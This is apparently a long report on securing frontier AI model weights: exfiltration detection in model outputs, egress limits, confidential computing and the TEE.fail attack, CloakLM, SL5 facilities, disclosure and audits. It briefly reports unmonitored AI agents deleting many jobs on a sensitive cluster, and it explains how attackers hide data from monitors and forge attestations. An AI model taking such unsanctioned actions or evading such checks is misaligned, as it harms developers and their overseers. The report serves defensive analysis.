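The paper left open how to combine many slightly suspicious tokens into one decision. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. The rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 replies. It also missed every theft by an attacker who did not know the seeds, because that attacker used only likely tokens, which the method classes as suspicious rather than dangerous.

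Their own test first measures how often honest replies contain disagreements and how large these are. It then adds up the evidence across replies, limiting the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long it runs. On four models it caught every theft by an attacker without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for the first measurement, and many updates would therefore require a developer to repeat it.

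An attacker who knows the seeds can limit changes to tokens on which honest servers might also disagree. Against such attackers, the test always detected a theft from Qwen3-32B that hid about 0.026 bits per token, but within 250 replies it never detected one from Qwen3-30B that hid 0.030 bits per token. Keeping the seeds secret from the servers would help, but a server normally needs the seed to sample tokens.

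At 0.030 bits per token, 200,000 accounts receiving ten pages a day would need about 1,100 years to collect two terabytes, or nearly 80 years with 14-fold compression. If each account received 100 times as much text, as one running AI agents might, collecting the compressed data would take about nine months. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen replies. A server that answers customers should therefore never hold a key that also opens stored copies of the weights elsewhere.

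Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so at least one frontier developer has taken part in this research. Neither paper reports that Anthropic uses the method on its own service.

### Why experts disagree about output limits

RAND describes a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some experts said the limits would be extremely useful for protection and barely affect legitimate work. Others said they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

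The two sides may disagree partly because they had different systems in mind. Researchers on a training cluster mostly need charts, scores and short samples of text, which take up little space. A strict limit on outgoing data there would cause them some inconvenience but could slow a thief by years.

A popular public service is much harder to limit. By the compression paper's estimate, 100 million users who each read ten pages a day receive three terabytes of text daily, more than an entire two-terabyte model. Under RAND's example limit of 5% of the model's size a year, one protected installation could serve only about 9,000 such users. The developer could run 11,000 installations, each with its own copy and limit, but an attacker who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the model from each and have the whole model within a day.

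The critics therefore have a strong case against relying on outgoing-data limits alone to protect public services. Output checks partly address this weakness by restricting how much of the legitimate traffic a thief can use. The case for limits is strongest for training and research systems, which also hold the newest models. A developer can introduce limits there before the debate about public services is settled.

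### Counting independent layers

RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, rising to eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the developer expects it to hold even after every other layer has failed. Testers are supposed to attack each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system, even if the others would have stopped the thief.

Stronger attackers call for more layers of defense because they know more secret flaws. RAND reports that a previously unknown software flaw sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a well-funded group could buy one that defeats a single layer, and a state may have dozens. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer, two layers reduce the chance of success to 1%, four to 0.01% and eight to one in 100 million.

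As with the shares of a split key, these figures hold only if the layers have no common weakness, such as one administrator account that can switch them all off. Putting the egress limit in a cable helps because no account can change it.

The number of layers also depends on where the attacker starts.

| What the attacker controls | Multi-party approval | Narrow interface | Egress limit | Output checks |
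|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's account | Blocks a request to copy | Blocks direct reading | Slows any theft | Do not apply |
| Two accounts that can approve each other's requests | Fails | Fails if they can change its code | Slows any theft | Do not apply |
| A server that runs the model | Does not apply, because the server already has the weights | Does not apply | Slows any theft | Can detect data hidden in replies |
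| An administrator account with power over all the software | Fails | Fails | Holds only if it is in hardware | Fail unless someone else runs them |

Against an intruder on a server that runs the model, a developer with all four measures has only two of the four layers RAND requires at SL4. One of those two is the egress limit, which may be too loose on a busy public service to count as a layer.

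## Confidential computing and isolated facilities

An attacker who controls a server running the model has got past most of the defences described so far, because an ordinary server has to hold the weights in readable form. Several newer designs aim to protect the weights even from such an attacker, and so to reduce the number of people and companies a developer has to trust. Some rely on special chips, others on sites with no outside connection.

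### Loading a model into protected memory

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a program's memory from the machine's operator, could work for an AI model on a cloud company's servers. Pattern Labs is the former name of the evaluation company Irregular. For one model, the process has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and uploads them to the cloud company's storage. A key service keeps the key.
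2. A server starts a small loading program in protected memory. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and of the software beneath it, which changes if anyone alters either.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key can unlock it, and that never leaves the protected memory.
4. The chip signs an attestation that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
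5. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match software the developer has approved. It then locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

A cloud administrator who copies the server's memory gets only encrypted data. If the administrator substitutes a program that saves the weights to disk, the fingerprint changes, so the program never receives the key. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let the administrator watch the program run. The administrator can still switch the server off or delete the files, which interrupts the service but does not expose the model.

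Large models run mainly on AI chips, which are separate from the server's main processor. In the simplest arrangement, only the AI chip can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. In another, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and encrypts them again for the AI chip, so both the processor and the chip must be secure. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's protections to isolate their memory.

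### What the developer still has to trust

The developer has to trust the chip maker, whose hardware isolates the memory and signs the attestation. It also has to trust the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, because anyone who can change the firmware can turn off the protections.

The loading program can read the weights, so a version that secretly sent them out would defeat the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the cloud company to be able to inspect the program's source code. They also warn that attackers could tamper with the machine that turns the source code into a working program. One remedy is a build process that always produces the same result from the same source code, so that each company can build the program separately and compare the results.

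The key service can run in three places. The easiest option is to use the cloud company's own service, under the developer's account. Confidential computing does not then protect against an impostor who takes over the developer's administrator account and edits the service's rules.

A developer that runs the key service on its own machine avoids this problem but must build the service securely, connect to it over an outside network and check attestations correctly. The third choice is to run the key service inside protected memory too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Some current systems have no permanent storage there, so the service would have to run without interruption, and a power failure could make the key impossible to recover.

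Wherever the key service runs, the developer can keep it offline except when a server needs to load the model. An intruder who steals an administrator's login could not use it to request the key while the service is offline.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's largest protected system covers one rack of chips, and that connections between racks do not get the same encryption. If a model is spread over several racks, one unprotected machine is enough to expose part of the weights. The paper adds that AI chips control access to their own memory but do not encrypt it, so someone who bypasses the access control may find readable weights there.

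### The TEE.fail attack

A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines protected memory with attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated the TEEs in recent Intel and AMD server processors using a recording device placed between the processor and its memory. The device cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

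The device recorded only encrypted data, but these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way. By looking for repeats, the researchers worked out secret keys, including one that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine.

The attack requires physical access to a machine and control of its operating system, but the machine does not have to be the one that holds the weights. With the key from one genuine processor, the researchers could sign false attestations for any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI programs that appeared to be protected but were not. If a key service trusts every genuine processor, an attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its processor's key and use it to have the weights' key sent to an unprotected computer.

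A frontier developer can close this gap more easily than the blockchain networks the researchers tested, some of which let anyone join. The developer knows which servers it rents, so its key service can reject any processor not on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues recommend both such lists and checks on each processor's location. The attacker would then need physical access to a listed machine inside a guarded data centre.

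The custodian's staff may have that access, so the attack gives some support to Habryka's side in the dispute over cloud insiders. However, the researchers do not report testing Amazon's Nitro System.

Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their processors are meant to stop, and neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory. The weakness came with a change that let Intel expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Large models need that much memory, so returning to the older method would not work.

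The Hacker News (2025) reported the TEE.fail attack in October 2025, weeks after two other attacks on confidential computing hardware, Battering RAM and WireTap. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, but the conditions it sets include protection against physical attacks. Processors whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models do not meet that condition. These processors can still stop a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the building, which is a large improvement on an ordinary server.

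### The cost of confidential computing

Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds a delay of about 10% to 20%, and say that most AI services run without it. If each request occupies the chips for that much longer, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on answering customers' requests would need to spend another $100 million to $200 million a year. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the extra spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the annual chance of theft by at least one or two percentage points. A developer could spend less by protecting only its most valuable models.

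Confidential computing also makes break-ins harder to investigate, because the developer's security team cannot look inside the protected memory either. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to wider use, along with the difficulty of managing keys for large numbers of servers. It reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to their public services.

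### Scattering the weights with CloakLM

CloakLM is a cheaper defence that needs no special hardware. Programs that run AI models usually store the weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order. Someone who copies the raw memory can use that order to put the model back together. CloakLM makes this harder in three ways:

- It loads the model's layers in a random order.
- It moves each two-megabyte block of weights to a random place in memory, and can do so again later.
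- It fills the connection between the main processor and the AI chip with dummy traffic, which leaves less room for a thief's.

Confidential computing protects against whoever controls the server, but CloakLM relies on the server's operating system and drivers being safe. It protects against attackers outside them, such as another customer's machine on the same network or someone who taps the hardware. An administrator who controls the operating system could look up where each block went.

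Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. By copying the chip's memory, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes when CloakLM was in use. They only simulated the second attack, a tap on the connection to the chip, and tested it on a small classifier instead of a language model. CloakLM cut the rebuilt classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

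The scattering did not measurably slow the models' answers. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per chip, which has little effect if it happens once every thousand or more processing steps. The dummy traffic adds about 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest.

The same traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. At those rates, a thief would need nearly six hours to copy a two-terabyte model instead of about half an hour.

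The eight-hour limit on rebuilding is short compared with the years a state could spend. The researchers' method was to try different arrangements of the pieces until one worked. Every weight is still readable in the copied memory, and at two bytes each, a two-megabyte block contains about a million of them in their original order. A patient thief might find patterns that show which blocks belong together, and the tests do not rule this out. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive rather than impossible, and they recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing.

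### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues also describe a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among proposed priorities for AI security and the module eighth.

An ordinary protected server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose commands. It would store its weights in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would carry them to the part that does the calculations but never out of the device. If someone tried to open the case, the module could erase its contents.

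Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in sealed devices of this kind, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need something close to a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing protection against tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years, and say the complete module is probably several years away. They suggest it should run less than 10% slower than an ordinary chip.

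The module would protect the weights only while the model is answering requests. Training happens elsewhere, so a thief could still take a late checkpoint, or the finished weights before the developer loads them. A chip built for today's kind of language model might also be unable to run the next kind, which is a serious risk for a device that takes years to develop. The module also would not stop a rival from distilling the model through its answers, which Gekker and colleagues regard as an open problem.

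### Inside an SL5 facility

The SL5 Task Force has begun to work out what the isolated network that RAND requires at SL5 would look like. Thiergart and colleagues' preliminary draft of March 2026 focuses on the parts that take years to prepare. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. NIST (2026) included a talk on the proposals in a July workshop on AI data centre security.

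The draft describes an outer network for research, training and internal use that has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several sites through encrypted links. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks for the systems that read the weights directly. Each enclave stays within one facility.

All of this equipment is in rooms with continuous walls, shielding against stray radio signals, and double doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. The rooms normally have no windows, and wireless devices are banned. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

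Researchers must test each program and have it signed before running it inside an enclave. Experiments designed by an AI model run on confined machines in the outer network, so that research can continue without a human reviewing every program.

An enclave strictly limits outgoing data, so anything large has to leave on an encrypted drive. A two-terabyte model driven for three hours moves at about 185 megabytes per second, faster than over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The delay is a problem for training, because chips that train a model together exchange updates constantly, whereas the draft's speculative alternative for separate sites is one delivery a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be impossible under the limit on outgoing data.

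Incoming data also needs checking, because an attacker could hide instructions or harmful examples in it. The draft requires the laboratory to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, and to have people review suspicious items. According to the draft, no available method reliably detects such material when the attacker is skilled.

**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. For people in top-level jobs, acquaintances are interviewed, monitoring is close and background checks are repeated every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at the lowest level. A private company can use only sources lawfully open to it, while government clearances also include inquiries into finances and foreign contacts and sometimes a polygraph test. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks can ever be good enough for SL5, and whether privacy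 laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring.

**Suppliers.** The laboratory keeps a list of its suppliers, assesses them continuously and requires them to hold their subcontractors to the same security requirements. It uses X-rays and electrical tests to check critical hardware for signs of tampering before using it.

**Uptime.** Some of the draft's measures put security ahead of availability, as RAND does at SL5. For example, each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. If each device is down 0.1% of the time and their outages don't overlap, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single device. The draft mentions encryption devices that stop all traffic when they fail, but doesn't settle how to provide spares.

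### Whether these designs remove vendor dependency

Each design reduces the number of outsiders who could expose the weights, but none removes them all.

| Design | Who loses the ability to read the weights | Who could still expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Cloud administrators without physical access | Chip and firmware makers, whoever controls the key service, and the builders of the approved program |
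| CloakLM | Some outsiders who copy raw memory | Anyone who controls the server's software, and the chip and firmware makers |
| Secure weight module | Administrators, and anyone who controls the surrounding software | The module's maker and whoever manages its keys |
| SL5 facility | Most remote attackers, and vendors that connect from outside | Chip and firmware makers, and staff who work with the enclaves |

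Even without confidential computing, a developer depends on its chip makers, because a hidden flaw in a chip could expose the weights. Confidential computing also makes the developer depend on the makers to protect the keys that certify genuine chips. An attacker who steals one of these keys can make an unprotected machine appear protected to the key service.

Developers also depend on the chip manufacturer for firmware. Under the SL5 draft, AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even from someone with full control of the server. As with other vendors' signed updates, this protection fails if an attacker obtains the signing key. A developer can lower that risk by having its key service reject any firmware version that its own staff have not reviewed. The developer still has to wait for the manufacturer to fix flaws, because it cannot install its own fixes.

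Buying from several suppliers helps prevent theft when an attacker must defeat every supplier's product, but not when defeating one is enough. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of defeating each product. If data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, the attacker must defeat both, and the chance of success falls to 0.04%. If a laboratory uses AI chips from two makers, each running its own copy of the model, the attacker needs to defeat only one, and the chance rises to about 4%, although the second maker does protect the laboratory against shortages.

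Most developers have little choice of chip maker. Jain and colleagues cite NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market as about 92%. The new designs therefore concentrate risk, because a flaw at NVIDIA could expose the models of several developers at once.

Testing chips on arrival provides limited reassurance. The SL5 draft asks laboratories to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. If someone had tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of them, and the test would still have to detect the tampering. A design flaw would be in every chip, but the chips might pass every test the buyer thought of.

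Developers have more influence if they start early. Thiergart and colleagues say that chipmakers must include security features before they finalise a chip's design, and that buyers cannot add them later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that chip companies participate in the project, so developers can use it to ask for what they need.

Concentrating trust in a few suppliers is probably worth accepting. A developer can examine them much more closely than it can examine every administrator at several cloud companies, and it needed the chip makers anyway. But it should still treat these suppliers as a remaining risk, especially if a state might be able to pressure them.

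### Serving customers from an isolated site

The public cannot access anything on the Task Force's network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research, where they expect a model's internal work to provide a growing share of its value. A developer that still depends on paying customers would lose most of its income if it kept its best model on such a network.

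RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for trained models that answer outside requests. The sites would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. One diode could carry requests in and another could carry answers out, so an intruder could not hold a normal two-way connection with the model.

A diode cannot detect pieces of the weights hidden in an answer, so the site would still need a limit on outgoing data. Under RAND's example limit, one installation could serve about 9,000 users, which is too few for a popular chatbot but may be enough for a government agency. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and trials, and says their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for most other uses.

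A commercial developer could instead isolate each new model until it goes on sale. After that, ordinary data centres would hold copies that a thief could try to steal. Isolation would still protect the developer's lead during the months before release, as well as any model the developer judged too dangerous to sell.

### How soon SL5 could be ready

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said the Task Force wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. The 2026 draft's target is that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues expect it to take longer, estimating that a laboratory would need about one year to reach SL3, two to three for SL4 and at least five for SL5, which would mean 2031 or later.

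RAND says the secure sites it proposes for answering requests can be built now with proven technology. Building one is a smaller task than securing a laboratory, because the site runs finished models on fixed software, while a laboratory also has to train new models and let researchers change them. But RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so a working site is still some way off.

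The later date seems more likely for a whole laboratory. The Task Force does not know whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, and chipmakers cannot add missing features to chips they have already designed.

The draft gives no price. Gekker and colleagues expect the cost to exceed what companies would pay on their own, because much of the benefit goes to the public, and they suggest government funding, shared secure sites or guaranteed purchases. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* similarly proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Some of this work needs the government for reasons other than money. A private company cannot run its own counter-intelligence service, and the US Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip suppliers, is open only to government contractors.

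## Whether outsiders can tell how well the weights are protected

Outsiders see very little of these defences directly, so they rely on what the company publishes, what officials and employees tell journalists, and occasional outside tests. A company's announcement that it limits outgoing data is a claim that the measure exists, not evidence that the limit works. Evidence is a result that would probably have been different if the limit had not worked, such as hired testers trying and failing to send out a large file.

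A company can sincerely believe its safeguards are working and be wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run for the outside workers who give feedback on Claude's answers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic's logs did not show the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk as very low in February and later had to correct that rating. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse. These filters do not protect weights, but an approval rule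 or a limit on outgoing data could also fail without the company noticing.

### The December 2026 assessments

The Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 appeared on December 4, 2026. Reuters could not verify what the report's two unnamed sources said about the companies' security assessments, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that even SL3 was well below what would stop a state like China, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

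Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema summarises. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to the Israeli news site ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers it uses for development. Ynet also notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

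The rating is hard to interpret without knowing who made the assessments, when, and which systems they covered. RAND describes its levels as guidelines, not as requirements or part of a compliance regime, so a company's level is an assessor's judgement rather than a certification. A company could also count as slightly below SL3 whether it lacks one SL3 measure or ten.

Anthropic's documents support part of the account. Its ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights, so the company does not claim to meet all of SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that stopping such insiders, or state attackers using new methods, would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer had reached that level of protection. OpenAI's rating depends more on Rosen and the unnamed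 sources.

### What companies commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
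| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on "unprecedented levels of security", and central records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, against thieves backed by leading states, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

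Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column unilaterally. It argues that if one developer stopped to build stronger protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay its own work if it clearly leads in building a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

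This is a weaker promise than the one it replaced. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), says the company could instead have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose. With the new wording, Anthropic is at least more candid about what it will do by itself. An outsider could check whether it finishes its research projects, but this would not show how hard the weights are to steal.

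Even the recommended SL4 may not be enough for the third row, because a model that could automate AI research would probably attract a top-priority state operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic allows for this by saying security should match the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime.

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's measures comes from the press. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people at the company, reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the number of staff who could see new algorithms and kept much of its technology on offline systems. To protect the weights, OpenAI also blocked every internet connection it had not specifically approved, according to Babel's account of the *FT* report. These measures are sensible, but a list of them includes no test results to show how well they work.

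Most frontier developers now address weight security in their published policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found it covered in 11 companies' policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On security against theft, the companies did much better at describing their measures and goals than at showing that the measures work.

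| Criterion | Highest score | Some other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures overall | Amazon, 74% | Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| A stated goal for security to meet | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| Proof that the measures meet the goal | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%, eight companies 10% or less |
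| Outside verification | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other company describes a substantive process |

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the policies promise, not what the companies do. Amazon did well partly because it filled nearly three pages with specifics, such as its encryption standards. A company could score well while breaking its promises, and a short policy would score badly even if the company's security were excellent. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document it had promised. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not version 3. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the policy that scored 90% for its security goal.

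### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and a company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then adopt matching measures, including multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored weights and outside security reviews. The Code does not require a particular RAND security level. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may learn much more than the public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has separate headings for security measures and their effectiveness.

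California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders or outsiders, but the developer decides how strong that protection should be. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a specific standard therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises very little. It would be hard to prove that xAI had broken its framework, because it refers only to "appropriate information security standards".

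SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the model to cause such harm would not have to report it under that provision.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 has separate rules for account recovery. If a help desk gave an impostor an engineer's login, this would count under the Code as a failure of the developer's general access controls. Under SB 53, it would depend on whether the developer had broken the commitments in its own framework. Both laws place the duty on the developer, not on its vendors or cloud hosts. A developer that wants a cloud company to keep access records, or a help desk to check identities in person, has to get this into the contract.

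### What an audit could test

Auditors can gather evidence that published policies don't provide. To test account recovery, they can call the help desk posing as an employee who has lost a security key. Senior managers approve the exercise in advance, the account exists only for the test, and a supervisor listens and can stop the call. The auditors record whether the agent followed the procedure and whether the automatic warnings reached the right people.

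A few calls can expose a weak procedure but cannot prove that one is strong. If none of *n* independent calls succeeds, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 20 test calls all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 calls, several times the 55 requests that the hypothetical laboratory receives in a year, and the agents would soon realise that most callers were testers. The auditors should therefore also examine the software. If it cannot issue a new key without a biometric match, a caller who persuades the agent gains little.

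Auditors can test key recovery with a drill in which the holders of a split key restore a test key that protects a worthless file. Under a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three holders should succeed and any two should fail. A lost share voided the cryptographers' election, and the drill would reveal such a loss before the developer needed the share. Afterwards, the auditors can check whether one help desk or administrator could have collected three shares, and whether using emergency access sets off an alarm.

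A vendor access map lists every outside company with an account, a token or a program in the developer's systems, and shows what each could reach. It should include the cloud hosts and anyone who can reset a login. Auditors can check the developer's list against the login records. Suppose the purchasing department lists 40 vendors, the login records show 36, and 30 appear in both, which makes 46 different vendors. If being in one source doesn't affect a vendor's chance of being in the other, the true total is about 40 × 36 ÷ 30, or 48, so about two vendors are missing from both. The real number may be higher, because a free tool that an employee connected without asking could also be missing from both.

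The most direct test is to try to steal dummy weights, a file of random numbers with the size and format of a real model. The developer stores the file under its normal protections and gives the testers a starting point, such as one researcher's account or control of a server. The testers should report how much data they got out before anyone stopped them, not just whether they got the whole file, because a thief could compress real weights, while random numbers hardly compress. Testers who took 100 gigabytes of a two-terabyte dummy would have only 5% of it, but a thief who took the same amount after compressing a real model of that size 14-fold would have 70% of the compressed file.

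Without such tests, a developer may take the absence of alarms as a sign that no one has broken in. Anthropic's August report describes a case in which an employee's AI agents were running unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, ai.rud.is reports. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, and the access route had by then been open for weeks.

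An outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise did not test how well the weights are protected. Anthropic's policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. Such a review could confirm that a risk report came out on time without testing whether the weights can be stolen.

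An audit also goes out of date. Anthropic's filters were off for 11 months, so an audit shortly beforehand would have given false reassurance for most of a year. Small automatic checks every week, such as trying to send a marked file past the egress limit, would catch such a failure much sooner.

### Publishing details or keeping them secret

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including egress limits, two-person approval and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. According to ai.rud.is, the public version omits caveats the company had attached to six of the ten, and the company did not say which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation but cannot tell whether those limitations are trivial.

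Publishing more would let outsiders find mistakes and contradictions. The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard began when an outsider compared its wording with what was publicly known about the company's cloud hosts, and the dispute led an employee to agree to seek clearer wording. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their security favorably. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes a specific commitment, others can no longer easily say that such a commitment is impractical.

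The objection to publishing security details is that they would also help a thief. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, warned that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. It described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, but removed the details from the public version, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. The full version circulated in the White House. Gladstone also said it had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Without the company's name or a description of what the thief took, outsiders cannot tell whether the theft included weights.

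Much of what outsiders need to judge a developer's security is of little use to an attacker. A developer could publish which classes of attacker it expects to stop, whether this covers its cloud hosts, who last tested its defences and when, and how many serious findings remain open. It could withhold the exact limit on outgoing data, the names of the people who approve copies and any flaw it has not yet fixed. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which is a good argument for publishing designs but not unfixed flaws.

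Confidential audits can cover information that the developer withholds from the public. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive its risk report with only legally necessary redactions and publish their comments, including whether they agree with what the company removed from the public version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy requires this review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its management, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

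This is a reasonable middle course, with two weaknesses. The auditor holds a guide to the developer's weak points, which makes it another vendor worth attacking. The detailed findings should therefore stay on the developer's premises. The developer also normally chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, and could require every developer to publish the same kind of short summary. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, but said that transparency alone was not enough for advanced AI.

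### Whether a private company can stop a leading state

One argument against relying on private companies is that some attackers have the resources of a state. RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

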